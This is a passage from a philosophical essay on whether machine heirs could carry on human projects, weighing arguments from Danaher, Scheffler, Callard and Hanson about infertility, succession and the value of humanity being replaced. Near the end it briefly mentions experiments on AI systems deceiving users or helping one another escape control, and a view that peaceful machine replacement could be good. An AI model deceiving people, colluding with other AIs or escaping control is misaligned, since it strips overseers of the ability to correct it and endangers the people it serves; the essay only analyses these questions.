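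But the infertility case doesn't quite support his inference. It shows that we care about strangers' children, and all of those strangers are human. We could have no special attachment to our own genes and still want our successors to be human. To test this, we would have to imagine the infertile world with sophisticated machines in it and see how much of the despair goes away.

Whether machines could carry on a person's project in a way that person would value probably depends on the project. Machines that never get cancer would have no use for a cure. A composer may be delighted that machines will go on playing her music, if they enjoy it. A mathematician might hope that they will build on her theorem, but not if they could have proved it in a second without her. If a grandmother wants somebody to keep cooking the family recipes, machines that don't eat would have no reason to do it.

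Danaher doesn't think we should worry much about whether artificial offspring would feel anything. We can never be certain that other people are conscious, so we judge by their behaviour, and he thinks we should judge machines the same way. But we have other evidence about people too. Their brains are like ours and developed in the same way, so their behaviour probably has similar causes. If engineers train a machine to talk like a person, its talk about joy is weaker evidence of joy than a person's would be.

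Machines also have to resemble us enough to count as heirs. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson imagines parents whose family has run a grocery for ten generations and who are tempted to disown their children for wanting to work in software. Most of us would tell the parents to relax, but Hanson thinks almost everyone would reject their descendants at some point, for example if they became unrepentant Nazis. He reports that some readers of his book about a future of copied human minds would rather everything ended than have such creatures inherit the world. Danaher's argument works only for heirs we wouldn't reject, and whether we will get such heirs depends on the premise about machines' aims.

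Callard finds the infertile world more horrifying than her own death, but she sees a problem with Scheffler's view. Humanity will end some day, and if our lives have value only because others will follow, the last generation's lives will have none. The generation before them will have lived for people whose lives were worthless, and so on back to us, which Callard calls a pyramid scheme. If the objection succeeds, it applies to machine heirs too, since more durable successors only postpone the end.

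Hanson replies with a result from game theory. Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before either, and so on back to the start. But if they never know whether the current round is the last, they can cooperate throughout. Hanson's point is that each generation can likewise reasonably expect successors, and only one will be wrong. Callard is not reassured, because she thinks we may be deceiving ourselves when the end is far away.

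Callard and Hanson also disagree about what would happen if everyone became infertile. Callard expects panic and cruelty. Hanson thinks people would be sad but would try to make the last generation a good one, as colonists on Mars might if they saw an asteroid destroy the Earth. Nobody has the evidence to decide between them. Danaher admits that readers who don't share Scheffler's despair are unlikely to be moved by the rest of the argument. For those who do, the despair is a good sign of what they value now, though it may not predict how they would feel after ten years in such a world.

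### Why the value of replacement doesn't affect its probability

Suppose two sisters agree that there is a 20% chance of machines peacefully replacing humanity. One thinks, like Shiller, that this would be wonderful, while the other sides with Williams. If the first sister changes her mind about Shiller, she should become much more worried but keep her estimate at 20%.

Hanson's charge is partly an exception, because his claim that AIs are no more likely than humans to kill us is a forecast. Experiments on whether machines deceive their users or help one another escape control could support or refute it, but feelings such as loyalty to humanity or pride in AIs as our children could not.

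People's values can still influence what happens. If most engineers at AI companies came to agree with the first sister, fewer of them would try to prevent replacement, and replacement would become more likely. The second sister should then raise her estimate above 20%. She could do this while thinking all their arguments were wrong, because she would be responding to what the engineers are likely to do.
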